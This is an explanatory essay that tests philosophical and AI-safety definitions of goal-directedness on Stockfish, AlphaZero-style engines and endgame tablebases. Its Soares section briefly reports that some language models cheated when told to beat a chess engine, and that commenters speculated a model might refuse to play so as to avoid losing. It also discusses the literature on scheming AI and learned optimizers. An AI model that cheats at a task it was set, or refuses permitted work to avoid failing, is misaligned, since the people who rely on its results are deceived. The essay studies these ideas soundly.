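# Goal-Directedness Tested on Chess and Go Programs

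## What the definitions say and how game programs choose moves

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts so as to bring about some outcome. People have it, falling stones don't, and computer programs lie somewhere in between. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about such programs for more than fifty years, and the stock example is a chess program. A good one beats every human who plays it, so it is natural to say that it is trying to win. Whether that is literally true depends on what "trying" requires. Under a behavioural definition, only the program's actions matter. It has the goal of winning if it acts like a player who is out to win, and would do so even in situations that never come up. A mechanistic definition requires certain internal parts, usually a representation of the goal and a process that uses it to select moves. A strong program can easily meet the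 behavioural definition and fail the mechanistic one.

Chess and Go are well suited to testing goal-directedness because the rules define winning, a stronger program can score any move, and some programs are simple enough for a person to read line by line. Computer scientists have called chess the "drosophila" of artificial intelligence since the mid-1960s, after the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories. Ensmenger (2011) explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that they seem to mean that a familiar and fairly simple object can yield knowledge about more complex ones.

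Board games also avoid a difficulty that arises in other settings. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes two mice racing for one piece of cheese. Each can see where the other moves but can't tell what the other smells, so a mouse that heads the wrong way may be bluffing or may just have a poor nose. Working out what either mouse is after requires reasoning about what each thinks the other is thinking, and so on, and the computation soon becomes unmanageable. In chess, both players see the whole board and take turns, so there is a best move that doesn't depend on guessing what the opponent is thinking, though it may be very hard to find.

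### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Most behavioural definitions go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which discusses how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. One way is to trace electrical energy through the circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This would work in principle but would be a "herculean labor". In practice, the physical stance is useful for breakdowns, such as predicting that the machine will do nothing because it is not plugged in. Someone who knows the program can instead take the design stance, which means following the program's instructions and assuming that every part does its job. The parts can range from routines that generate strategies down to single transistors. These predictions fail when something malfunctions.

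An opponent who takes the intentional stance ignores how the computer works and treats it as a rational player with goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), constraints (the rules) and information (where the pieces stand). The opponent then works out the computer's most reasonable move. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way. He noted that the method fails if the opponent misjudges what information the computer has, if the goals don't single out one best move, or if the opponent is the weaker player.

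No human can match a modern engine (a program that chooses moves in a board game), so nobody can predict its moves by working out the best move. People can still predict that the engine will win, but not how. That prediction is useful, but coarser than the kind Dennett had in mind.

Dennett thought that doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were misplaced. By his definition, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behavior, and the choice of stance is a practical one. Anyone can refuse the intentional stance and "accept its checkmates". The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

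### Behaviour and mechanism

Critics of this view think it leaves out what they most want to know. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) sets a mechanistic definition beside the behavioural one: a system is mechanistically goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The two definitions are only loosely connected, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A program that solves mazes might search the passages systematically, or it might apply good rules of thumb. A commenter on the post objected that two such programs would behave alike on the mazes someone had tried but differently on others.

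In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes the same point with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One calculates the best move from the rules and the position, while the other looks up the position in a giant table of moves. They play identically. If the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the calculating program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah takes this to suggest defining a system as goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

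This definition is still behavioural, since it depends only on what the system would do. Under it, behaviour can distinguish the two programs if behaviour outside the usual range counts. But the example works partly because the calculating program takes the rules as an input. Most chess engines have the rules written into their code, so reversing them means editing the program, which arguably makes it a different program. For a chess engine, new circumstances therefore mostly have to be unusual positions under the same rules.

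Mechanistic definitions also have problems. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a goal need not be wholly inside the system that pursues it. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow and so reliably get cheese, without any internal representation of cheese. Similarly, a chess network might head for positions resembling ones that led to wins in training, without any internal representation of checkmate. It could be described as pursuing either winning or the resemblance, and nothing in ordinary positions would distinguish the two. Mechanistic definitions also can't exclude behaviour entirely. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* points out that a purely structural definition limits what a system can do by restricting its internal structure.

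### Why any behaviour maximises something

One way to define "pursues a goal" exactly is to use the utility function from economics, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to prefer. A system maximises expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest average utility, where each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. It seems easy to infer from this that a very intelligent machine, being consistent, will pursue goals.

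Shah argued in 2018 that the step fails, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a chess program that plays White and always begins by pushing the pawn in front of its king's bishop one square and then the pawn in front of its king's knight two squares. Black can reply with checkmate on the fourth move of the game, counting each player's turns separately. Now define a utility function over complete records of games:

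U(game) = 1 if every White move in the record is the one this program would play there, and 0 otherwise.

No player can score more than 1 on U, and the program scores 1 every time. It therefore maximises U perfectly, even though it has just lost the game about as fast as the rules allow. The same construction works for a program that shuffles a rook back and forth, or a robot that only twitches.

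One could exclude such functions and allow only those that depend solely on the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss). The program then scores as badly as it should. But the theorem doesn't justify this restriction, so the justification has to come from elsewhere. In chess it comes from the rules. For a system trained by grading results, it might come from the training, since nothing there would sustain a preference for one particular sequence of moves. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah's conclusion, taking goal-directed to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's logic still holds, because we learn nothing from being told that a system maximises a utility function until someone specifies which functions count.

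The usual reply is to accept this and add a condition. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Fernandez, 2019) proposes that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising some utility function. "Best" can mean needing the least computation. One could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but in most situations it is easier to think about how to win from the current position. "Best" can also mean shortest. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and then uses a specially built utility function to select each twitch. The pawn-pushing program fails too, because its utility function already contains the complete list of its moves, so the maximising machinery only adds length.

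This is a good answer to the pawn-pusher, but which model is easiest to use depends on who is predicting. Shah replied under Fernandez's post that for many people the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about laptops taking over the world. Program length depends less on the predictor, since changing the programming language alters it by at most a fixed amount, but nobody knows how to find the shortest program that predicts a complicated system. Another commenter objected that checking whether the goal-based model fits requires already having calculated the behaviour it was meant to predict.

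With the source code and a fast computer, one can predict a deterministic engine's every move by running a copy. The goal-based explanation, that the engine plays to win, only narrows the choice to a few good moves, so the mechanical explanation is clearly more accurate. But the code may consist largely of a procedure for comparing outcomes and choosing the best. In that case, it is hard to call the mechanical explanation better than the goal-based one, because it contains the goal-based one.

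### Five criteria

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goals and identified five properties that a definition of goal-directedness should address. They offered these as tests that a definition may fail only if its defender gives a good reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* reproduces the list and adapts it to a system's internal workings.

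The first criterion concerns what counts as a goal. Given Shah's argument, not every utility function can count. "Win the game" should qualify, but "play exactly these moves" should not. It is less clear where to draw the line, and even sensible goals are hard to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. In chess, programs that aim to win, to win quickly or never to lose would choose the same move in a great many positions, so an observer has to find positions where their choices differ.

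The idea of explanatory power comes from Dennett. Assuming that a system has the goal should help us predict its behavior better than a purely mechanical account would, and the more goal-directed the system is, the more this assumption should help.

Generalization means that the system adapts when circumstances change and keeps pursuing the same outcome. Psychologists have long used this criterion to distinguish goal-directed action from habit, at first in experiments on rodents. Habits are automatic, inflexible and take little effort, while goal-directed action takes more effort and adapts. By this test, a chess program that plays well only in positions like those it was trained on would seem habitual rather than goal-directed.

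Far-sightedness, the tendency to weigh long-term consequences, is a criterion for goal-directedness that comes almost entirely from writers on AI risk, who worry about machines with long plans. Outside that literature, a system that looks one step ahead can still count as pursuing a goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* drops the criterion on the grounds that the internal difference between a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one may be a single number, the discount applied to later rewards. In a game, one can ask precisely how many moves ahead a consequence can lie and still affect the present choice.

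Finally, Shimi, Campolo and Collman divide competence into how far a system can get towards its goal and how efficiently it moves there. Goal-directedness requires only a minimum of the first. A beginner who loses every game may be trying as hard as a grandmaster, and on Dennett's view they differ in the quality of their beliefs about the board. Efficiency, by contrast, should rise with goal-directedness. But chess gives no bonus for a quick win, so a program that takes longer than necessary in a won position has not obviously failed at anything.

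### How engines choose moves

Each legal move from a position leads to a new position, and the opponent's replies lead to further ones. The game tree is the branching diagram of all these continuations. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a tree four moves deep has roughly 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 branches, or 1.5 million. In Go, a player typically has around 250 legal moves for much of the game.

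If a program could follow every branch to the end of the game, it could label each final position +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and work backwards. A position is worth the highest value among the positions that can follow it when the program is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is to move. Programmers call this rule minimax. Suppose the program has two moves. The first allows replies worth +1 and −1 to the program, and the second allows replies worth 0 and +1. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth −1 and the second is worth 0, and the program plays the second.

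Chess trees are far too large to search to the end, so engines stop after some number of moves and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. A crude one adds up material, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight and nine for a queen. The engine then runs minimax on these estimates. Practical engines use alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the minimax result.

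Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand, and the breakthrough came from Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree unevenly, one line of play at a time. In each round the program follows a path down the tree from the current position, adds a new position at the end, estimates its value and uses the estimate to update every position on the path. Early programs made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. After many rounds the program plays the move it has tried most often.

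Neural networks improved both halves of the method. A policy network takes a position and gives a probability to each legal move, which tells the search where to look. A value network takes a position and predicts the result, which replaces the random games. In AlphaZero, the program with which the company DeepMind mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, the walk down the tree follows at each step the move with the highest value of

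Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimated result of the move, P is the probability the policy network assigns to it, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is large for a move with a high P that the search has rarely tried. As n grows, that term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q.

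AlphaZero started with random networks and learned by playing against itself, searching before each move. Training then adjusted the policy network towards the moves that the search had favoured and the value network towards the results of the games. As the networks improved, the searches improved too, which gave better targets for the next round of training. Apart from the rules, the only information about which moves and positions were good came from the game results. Developers can also train a policy network on records of human games, using the moves the humans played as targets, including their blunders.

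A trained policy network can play without external search, meaning without a separate program that tries out sequences of moves. It plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The definitions start to diverge here. In a minimax program, the parts that a mechanistic definition requires are easy to identify, since the scores are the goal and the comparison is the process. A policy network on its own is a large array of numbers, and no programmer wrote a goal into it. It might have learned a huge stock of patterns. It might also look ahead internally, using information about future moves to choose the present one, or even search, comparing several lines of play. Its moves alone may not show which of these it does.

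### Looking inside a network

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have three main tools for finding out what these numbers do.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network represents that the king is in check, a researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, records the activations, labels each position "check" or "no check", and trains the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a classifier can read the location of every piece from a photograph of a chessboard, though the photograph does nothing with that information. A powerful probe may also calculate the answer itself from raw facts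 about the board, so researchers tend to keep probes simple and run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

To find out whether a network uses the information it contains, researchers have to change its internal activity. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one position, saves part of its activity, and inserts that part while the network processes another position. If the preferred move changes, the output depends on the information in that part. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations, such as the average difference in activations between won and lost positions, to shift the output in a particular direction. Successful steering shows that the pattern can affect the choice of move. It is weaker evidence about what normally determines that choice, because the network may never produce such activity on its own. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its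 Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes intervention tests to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store them.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can identify a network's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers set during training. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same goal can take so many internal forms that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. However, the test was hard and unusual because it compared the raw weights of separately trained networks, which can arrange the same computation in many ways. A probe trained on the activations of a single chess network has to learn only one arrangement.

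## Stockfish: a program with a written search and evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers develop in the open, and it is the strongest engine in regular competition. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it has won the Top Chess Engine Championship for the twelfth season in a row. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026), it examines more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. Programmers wrote its search by hand and anyone can read the code, so it is about the easiest possible case for a mechanistic definition.

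### How Stockfish picks a move

Stockfish builds its game tree by listing the legal moves and the replies to each, and prunes it with alpha-beta search. Suppose the engine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each, which makes six positions beyond the current one. The table gives scores for the four positions after the opponent's replies, in pawns, from the engine's side.

| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
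|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +3 |
| B | B1 | −2 |
| B | B2 | never calculated |

The engine looks at A first. The opponent would reply A1, which is worse for the engine than A2, so A is worth +1. The engine then looks at B1 and gets −2. The opponent can hold the engine to −2 by choosing B1, whatever B2 is worth, so B can't beat A and the engine skips B2. "Alpha-beta" is named after two running bounds. Alpha is the score the engine can already count on (+1 here), and beta is the most the opponent has to allow.

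The amount of work this saves depends on the order in which the engine looks at the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four final positions. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives a formula for the best case, in which the engine always looks at the best move first. With W moves in every position and an even depth D, the engine then scores 2·W^(D/2) − 1 final positions instead of W^D. For 35 moves and a depth of four, that is 2,449 positions instead of about 1.5 million.

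To order its moves well, Stockfish searches one move deep, then two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. Results stored in each round help sort the moves for the next. Stockfish also takes shortcuts that, unlike alpha-beta, can change the answer. *General terms*, a glossary in the Stockfish documentation, describes several. In late move reductions, the engine searches the moves near the bottom of its list less deeply. In futility pruning, it skips quiet moves in positions that already look bad, assuming that a quiet move rarely improves a position much. It may search lines that involve a check more deeply. "Depth 30" is therefore the number of a round, and individual lines can be much longer or shorter.

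Stockfish scores the position at the end of each line it searches. A score taken in the middle of an exchange would be misleading, because a queen capturing a pawn looks like a gain until the opponent takes the queen. So Stockfish first plays out the captures until the position is quiet, which is called a quiescence search.

Then it applies its evaluation function. Until 2020 this was a formula that chess experts had written and tuned. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network, and Stockfish 16 dropped the formula in June 2023, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, so today only the search is written by hand. The network in Stockfish 14 has four layers, takes in yes-or-no facts about where the pieces stand in relation to the kings, and outputs one number (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022, *Chess AI*). The developers first trained it on the scores that millions of positions received after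 a moderately deep search, so that one quick calculation could stand in for several moves of search, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

### An optimizer with no idea that it exists

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the best-known mechanistic definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition doesn't depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search and its designer did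 the optimizing.

Stockfish passes the test easily, as any minimax program does. Hubinger and colleagues name planning algorithms as a standard example of optimizers. The evaluation network alone would fail because it scores a position without comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of most image classifiers.

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in whether training might produce such a search inside a network without anyone intending it. They assumed that a system with a search would have a coherent objective, though they admitted in a footnote that they didn't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

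In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo found the definition inadequate, partly because it is unclear what "explicitly represented" means, and proposed six criteria for goal-directed agency. Self-awareness means the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning means it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones, and consequentialism means it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale means its choices respond to large or distant effects. Coherence means all its parts work towards the plan it judges best, and flexibility means it adapts its plans when circumstances change. All six are matters of degree, and a system can count as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of them.

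Stockfish plans and weighs outcomes more thoroughly than any human player, and no part of the program works against the rest. It can adapt to any legal move an opponent makes, but to nothing else. It has no self-awareness, since nothing in its input or code describes a computer, an opponent or Stockfish itself. It also fails on scale, because although a checkmate 29 moves away can change its choice, its search covers nothing that happens after the game or off the board.

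Whether that makes Stockfish goal-directed depends on why we are asking. Ngo wanted to identify machines that might seek power in the world, and for that purpose self-awareness and scale matter a lot. They matter less if we only want to know whether Stockfish acts to bring about a win, since a mouse can seek a piece of cheese without knowing that the mouse itself is part of the world.

### Is the goal to win or to score well?

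"Winning" only partly describes Stockfish's explicit objective, if it has one. Stockfish ranks a forced checkmate above any estimate, so where the search reaches the end of the game, its objective is the actual result. When few pieces remain, it can also look up the result in a stored table of perfect play. But for most of the game, it picks the move that leads to the best estimate some way ahead. Marsland points out that a chess program treats each position at the edge of its search as if the game ended there. Perhaps Stockfish's goal is to reach positions that its network scores highly, and it wins as a side effect.

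In older programs, the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search interacted to produce unpredictable errors. Hans Berliner called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Friedel (2020) goes through one of Berliner's examples in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. White is going to lose a bishop because Black's pawns are about to trap it. A program playing White and looking three moves ahead finds that it can offer a pawn, let Black take it, and then retreat the bishop. Black's next pawn push will trap the bishop anyway, but the push lies beyond the third move, and the quiescence search ignores it because it isn't a capture. So the program gives up a pawn as if this saved the bishop. On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, and the program gives up a rook for a lesser piece.

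In another of Friedel's positions, Black wins easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead moved four pawns, one after another, to squares where White's bishop could take them. These moves delayed the loss of the rook but turned a won game into a draw.

Human players learned to exploit this. Friedel describes a position from 1983 in which White could capture a knight for free but would then lose to Black's advancing pawns. Playing White against a popular chess computer of the time, he left the knight alone and moved his king away from it. The computer gave up its pawns to postpone the capture, and Friedel escaped with a draw. In Dennett's terms, he had to abandon the intentional stance, or at least the assumption that his opponent would do what was best for winning, and instead predict its moves from the design of its search.

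Those programs either had the goal of a high score three moves ahead and achieved it, or had the goal of winning and failed out of ignorance of what came later. Evidence from deeper searches supports the second explanation. Friedel gave the rook position to a modern engine with a thousandth of a second per move, and it still won as Black. It would be odd to say that the older programs had a different goal from the newer one when the newer one simply searches further.

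The effect still occurs, but only in much harder positions. Plaskett's Puzzle is a chess problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White appears to be losing but can force checkmate by giving away a bishop and promoting pawns to knights instead of queens. The original version contains a mistake that lets Black escape the mate, though White still wins.

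Maharaj and colleagues gave the original position to Stockfish 14. At depth 30, it rated its top choice for White at −3.6 pawns, or an 11% chance of winning, and the correct first move was not among its top five. At depth 39, it rated the correct move at +5.4 pawns, or 94%. In a corrected version, the forced mate is 29 moves deep, counting both players' moves, but Stockfish didn't find it until around depth 40. The bishop sacrifice looks bad, so it probably lands near the bottom of the move list, where late move reductions make Stockfish search less deeply.

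Leela didn't find the mate. It examined 60 million positions in the corrected puzzle, of which 92% followed a tempting knight capture and less than 0.5% followed the winning move. Stockfish examined about 1.9 billion, but it is built to examine far more positions than Leela. By the ratio usual in engine tournaments, Leela had 34 times as much computing power in this test. Once Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. The two engines failed and succeeded in different places because they distribute their search differently, and nothing in the results suggests that they pursued different outcomes.

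Stockfish's estimate behaves like a belief about who is going to win. The puzzle results would also fit a goal of reaching a high estimate as far ahead as Stockfish can see, since a deeper search also gives better information about future estimates. But that goal doesn't explain why checkmate outranks every estimate, because a program that only collected high scores would have no reason to end a game it was winning. It also fits badly with correction history, a feature of Stockfish 18 that adjusts the network's scores during a search based on what the search has found. When people learn more about the facts, they normally revise their beliefs rather than the goal that made them look. The scale also suggests that the estimate is a belief, since Stockfish has reported its scores since late 2022 so that +1 pawn means a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent.

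This fails in some positions, such as fortresses, where the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never get through. The game is a draw, but an engine that counts the extra pieces may rate it as winning, and no practical search gets far enough to correct the mistake. The engine could then reject a line with a real chance of winning and choose a fortress with a higher score. Stockfish 18 handles fortresses much better than earlier versions did, but when it misjudges one, it still has only the estimate to guide its choice of move.

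### The queen that comes out early

Behaviour can also suggest goals that appear nowhere in a program. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program, at any level, represented the idea that the queen should come out early. Dennett used the example in 1977 against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that having a belief or desire means having an internal representation with that content.

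*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Fodor's answer that a thinker has to represent what it reasons about, but not every rule its reasoning follows. The chess program represents the board but never consults a rule about queens, so Fodor's theory doesn't require it to contain one.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) considers several ways such a program might come to bring its queen out early. The program might consider low-value pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its evaluation rewards aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, it will go through the other pieces and reach the queen too soon. Or its plan for controlling the centre might be poor, so that good opponents keep forcing it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, the goal of getting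 the queen out belongs to the opponent. The program might even contain an instruction to bring the queen out early, which it carries out without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled.

An observer could tell some of these cases apart without reading the code. If weak opponents never draw the queen out, the early queen moves are a by-product of the struggle for the centre. If the program gives up material just to make room for the queen, the early queen moves look much more like a goal. Reading the code is more direct, but it no longer settles every case for Stockfish, because a bias towards early queen moves that no programmer wrote could now be in the weights of the evaluation network, where nobody could find it by reading.

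### Clean and messy goals

Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes two ways of being goal-directed. A clean system has a "goal slot" and separate machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot, so changing the contents redirects the whole system. In a messy system, the apparent goal comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in between, and admits to not being entirely clear about the distinction. Messy systems tend to be brittle. For example, AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but goes wrong in others.

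Stockfish comes very close to a clean separation between search and goal. When its developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020, they kept the old evaluation formula, and the same search could use either. Stockfish therefore had something close to a literal goal slot, though both evaluations estimated the same thing.

The search would work less well with a very different goal. If someone replaced the network with a function that rewards having knights on the edge of the board, the search would still run, but futility pruning would throw out quiet knight moves on the assumption that they can't help much, when they would now be the best moves. The programmers built some knowledge of what usually wins at chess into the search to make it faster. Carlsmith expects the same pressure elsewhere, because minds that have to perform quickly in a narrow range of situations do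 well to rely on rules of thumb that suit those situations.

### Wanting to win, on the board

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and in spite of many obstacles. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, so it already has some wanting of this kind, though Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

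The larger argument is that long, difficult real-world tasks require the same persistence, so AI systems that can do them will also want things in this sense. They might want something other than what their developers trained them to pursue.

A commenter objected that a chess program doesn't want to win even in the behaviorist sense, because it does nothing when its opponent tips over the board, swaps some pieces or refuses to make the program's moves for it. The commenter concluded that Soares has a problem either way. If the program counts as wanting to win, then knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will act in the real world. If it doesn't count, then an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

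Stockfish's behavior supports the objection. If someone swaps two pieces and the new position is legal, Stockfish searches it as it would any other. If the new position is impossible, Stockfish 19 prints an error message and shuts down. In a real game it would then lose on time, but its search never takes that possibility into account.

Another commenter replied that a chess program's training, inputs and outputs limit what it can know and pursue. Because it only takes in positions and puts out moves, it can want to win only within that space. This seems right, and it largely accepts the first half of the objection. The claim that Stockfish wants to win is about chess positions and supports no predictions about anything else. The commenter also warned about systems with wider limits. A model that has learned from all available human writing, can output any text, and is trained under extreme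 pressure never to lose at chess has options that Stockfish lacks. Some language models have cheated when told to beat a chess engine. Other commenters expected such training to produce a language model that is good at chess, or one that refuses to play because refusing also avoids losing.

Another doubt about Soares's claim, which applies especially well to Stockfish, is that a system may be good at answering "which action would bring about the most X?" without wanting X. When someone uses Stockfish to analyse a game, it finds the best move for White and then the best move for Black, so it isn't steering the whole game towards either player's win. It does that only when a person or another program asks it about one side's moves and then plays them.

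## Endgame tablebases: perfect play from a stored table

Late in a game, Stockfish can look up positions in stored tables called endgame tablebases. A tablebase gives the result of perfect play for every position with a certain number of pieces, kings included. A program that plays from a tablebase needs no evaluation function and looks at most one move ahead, yet it wins every won position and never loses a drawn one, against any opponent.

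### Filling the table backward from checkmate

Programs build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backward. The table below follows a few positions from the ending of king and queen against king. Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row.

| White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
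| c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | lost in 0 | checkmate |
| c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | lost in 0 | checkmate |
| c6 | h7 | b8 | White | won in 1 | queen to b7 |
| c6 | h7 | d8 | White | won in 1 | queen to d7 |
| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | lost in 2 | b8 and d8 are the only legal squares, and both lose |
| d5 | h7 | c8 | White | won in 3 | king to c6 |

The program first labels every checkmate "lost" for the side to move. It then labels a position "won" if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and "lost" if every legal move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this step until a pass adds no new labels. Any position still unlabelled is a draw.

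Captures and promotions turn one ending into another. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, explains that the program therefore needs finished tables for every ending they can produce. The program builds tables for endings with fewer pieces first and, among endings with the same number of pieces, starts with those that have no pawns.

The labels include a distance because a player who knew only which positions were won could move from one to another forever without winning. Tables measure distance in different ways. Suppose White can give checkmate on the second turn, or take a rook at once and give checkmate on the third. A player following a table that counts moves to checkmate will choose the faster checkmate, while one following a table that counts moves to the next winning capture will take the rook. Both players win, but an observer might well think they have different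 goals.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set of seven-piece tables in 2018, after five months of computing. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports that the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, about 0.35 bits per position. In its longest ending, Black can hold out for 1,034 moves, counting both sides' moves, before White makes a winning capture.

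There are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven, and a game starts with 32. In February 2026 Lichess released a 63-tebibyte table for 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, covering most of those in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way to promotion. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes a win that takes the winning side 584 moves, though only if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or pawn move.

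### What the definitions say about it

Under a purely behavioural definition, a tablebase is at least as goal-directed as any engine that searches, provided the test uses only positions the table covers. In practice, even their results are hard to tell apart. A user in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* posted the results of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version with tables scored 50.2%, which is within the margin of error. Stockfish's search already plays these endings so well that perfect information hardly helps.

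Under a mechanistic definition, a stored list of best moves has zero goal-directedness, because it contains no search and does not compare outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues would presumably class it with their example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer.

However, real tablebases store results and distances, not moves. To answer a query, the Lichess server also looks up the positions that can come next, and a player then picks the move with the best entry. This compares options by an explicit score, so it arguably satisfies Hubinger and colleagues' definition, though it looks only one move ahead. Storing the best move for each position would remove even this comparison, and the program would play exactly the same games with no search at all. It would be strange if this change took away the program's goal, so the one-move comparison probably shouldn't count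 for much in deciding whether it has one. Nearly all the computation went into finding the distances, before the game began.

### Block's lookup table

Philosophers have mostly discussed lookup tables in connection with intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Whatever a visitor types, a simple machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and types the next line. The machine can keep up its side of any conversation, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that its replies show only the programmers' intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

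To show that people already use the word this way, Block describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, and he seems brilliant until someone notices that the moves aren't his own.

Applied to goals, the same argument would imply that a tablebase only appears to be trying to win. But a tablebase is not much like Jones, because no grandmaster or programmer chose its moves, and nobody had worked out the 1,034-move ending before a computer did. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that programs can outplay the people who write them, so a program can find a forced win that its programmers never thought of.

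McDermott's main objection is that Block's table needn't come from people. If a program models a human mind and only has to run for an hour, automatic rules could convert it into a table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with beliefs should credit the table with them too. Such a table would need about 10^17,500 entries, far more than would fit in the visible universe. Retrograde analysis similarly produces a table that records what an exhaustive search would find, but this table fits on a few hard drives.

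Engines already combine search with lookup. Stockfish, for example, stores results during a search and reuses them later in the same search. If it kept them all from game to game, it would gradually search less and look up more, and it is hard to say at what point it would stop playing to win. This is a reason to doubt any definition of goal-directedness that uses search as a sharp cutoff.

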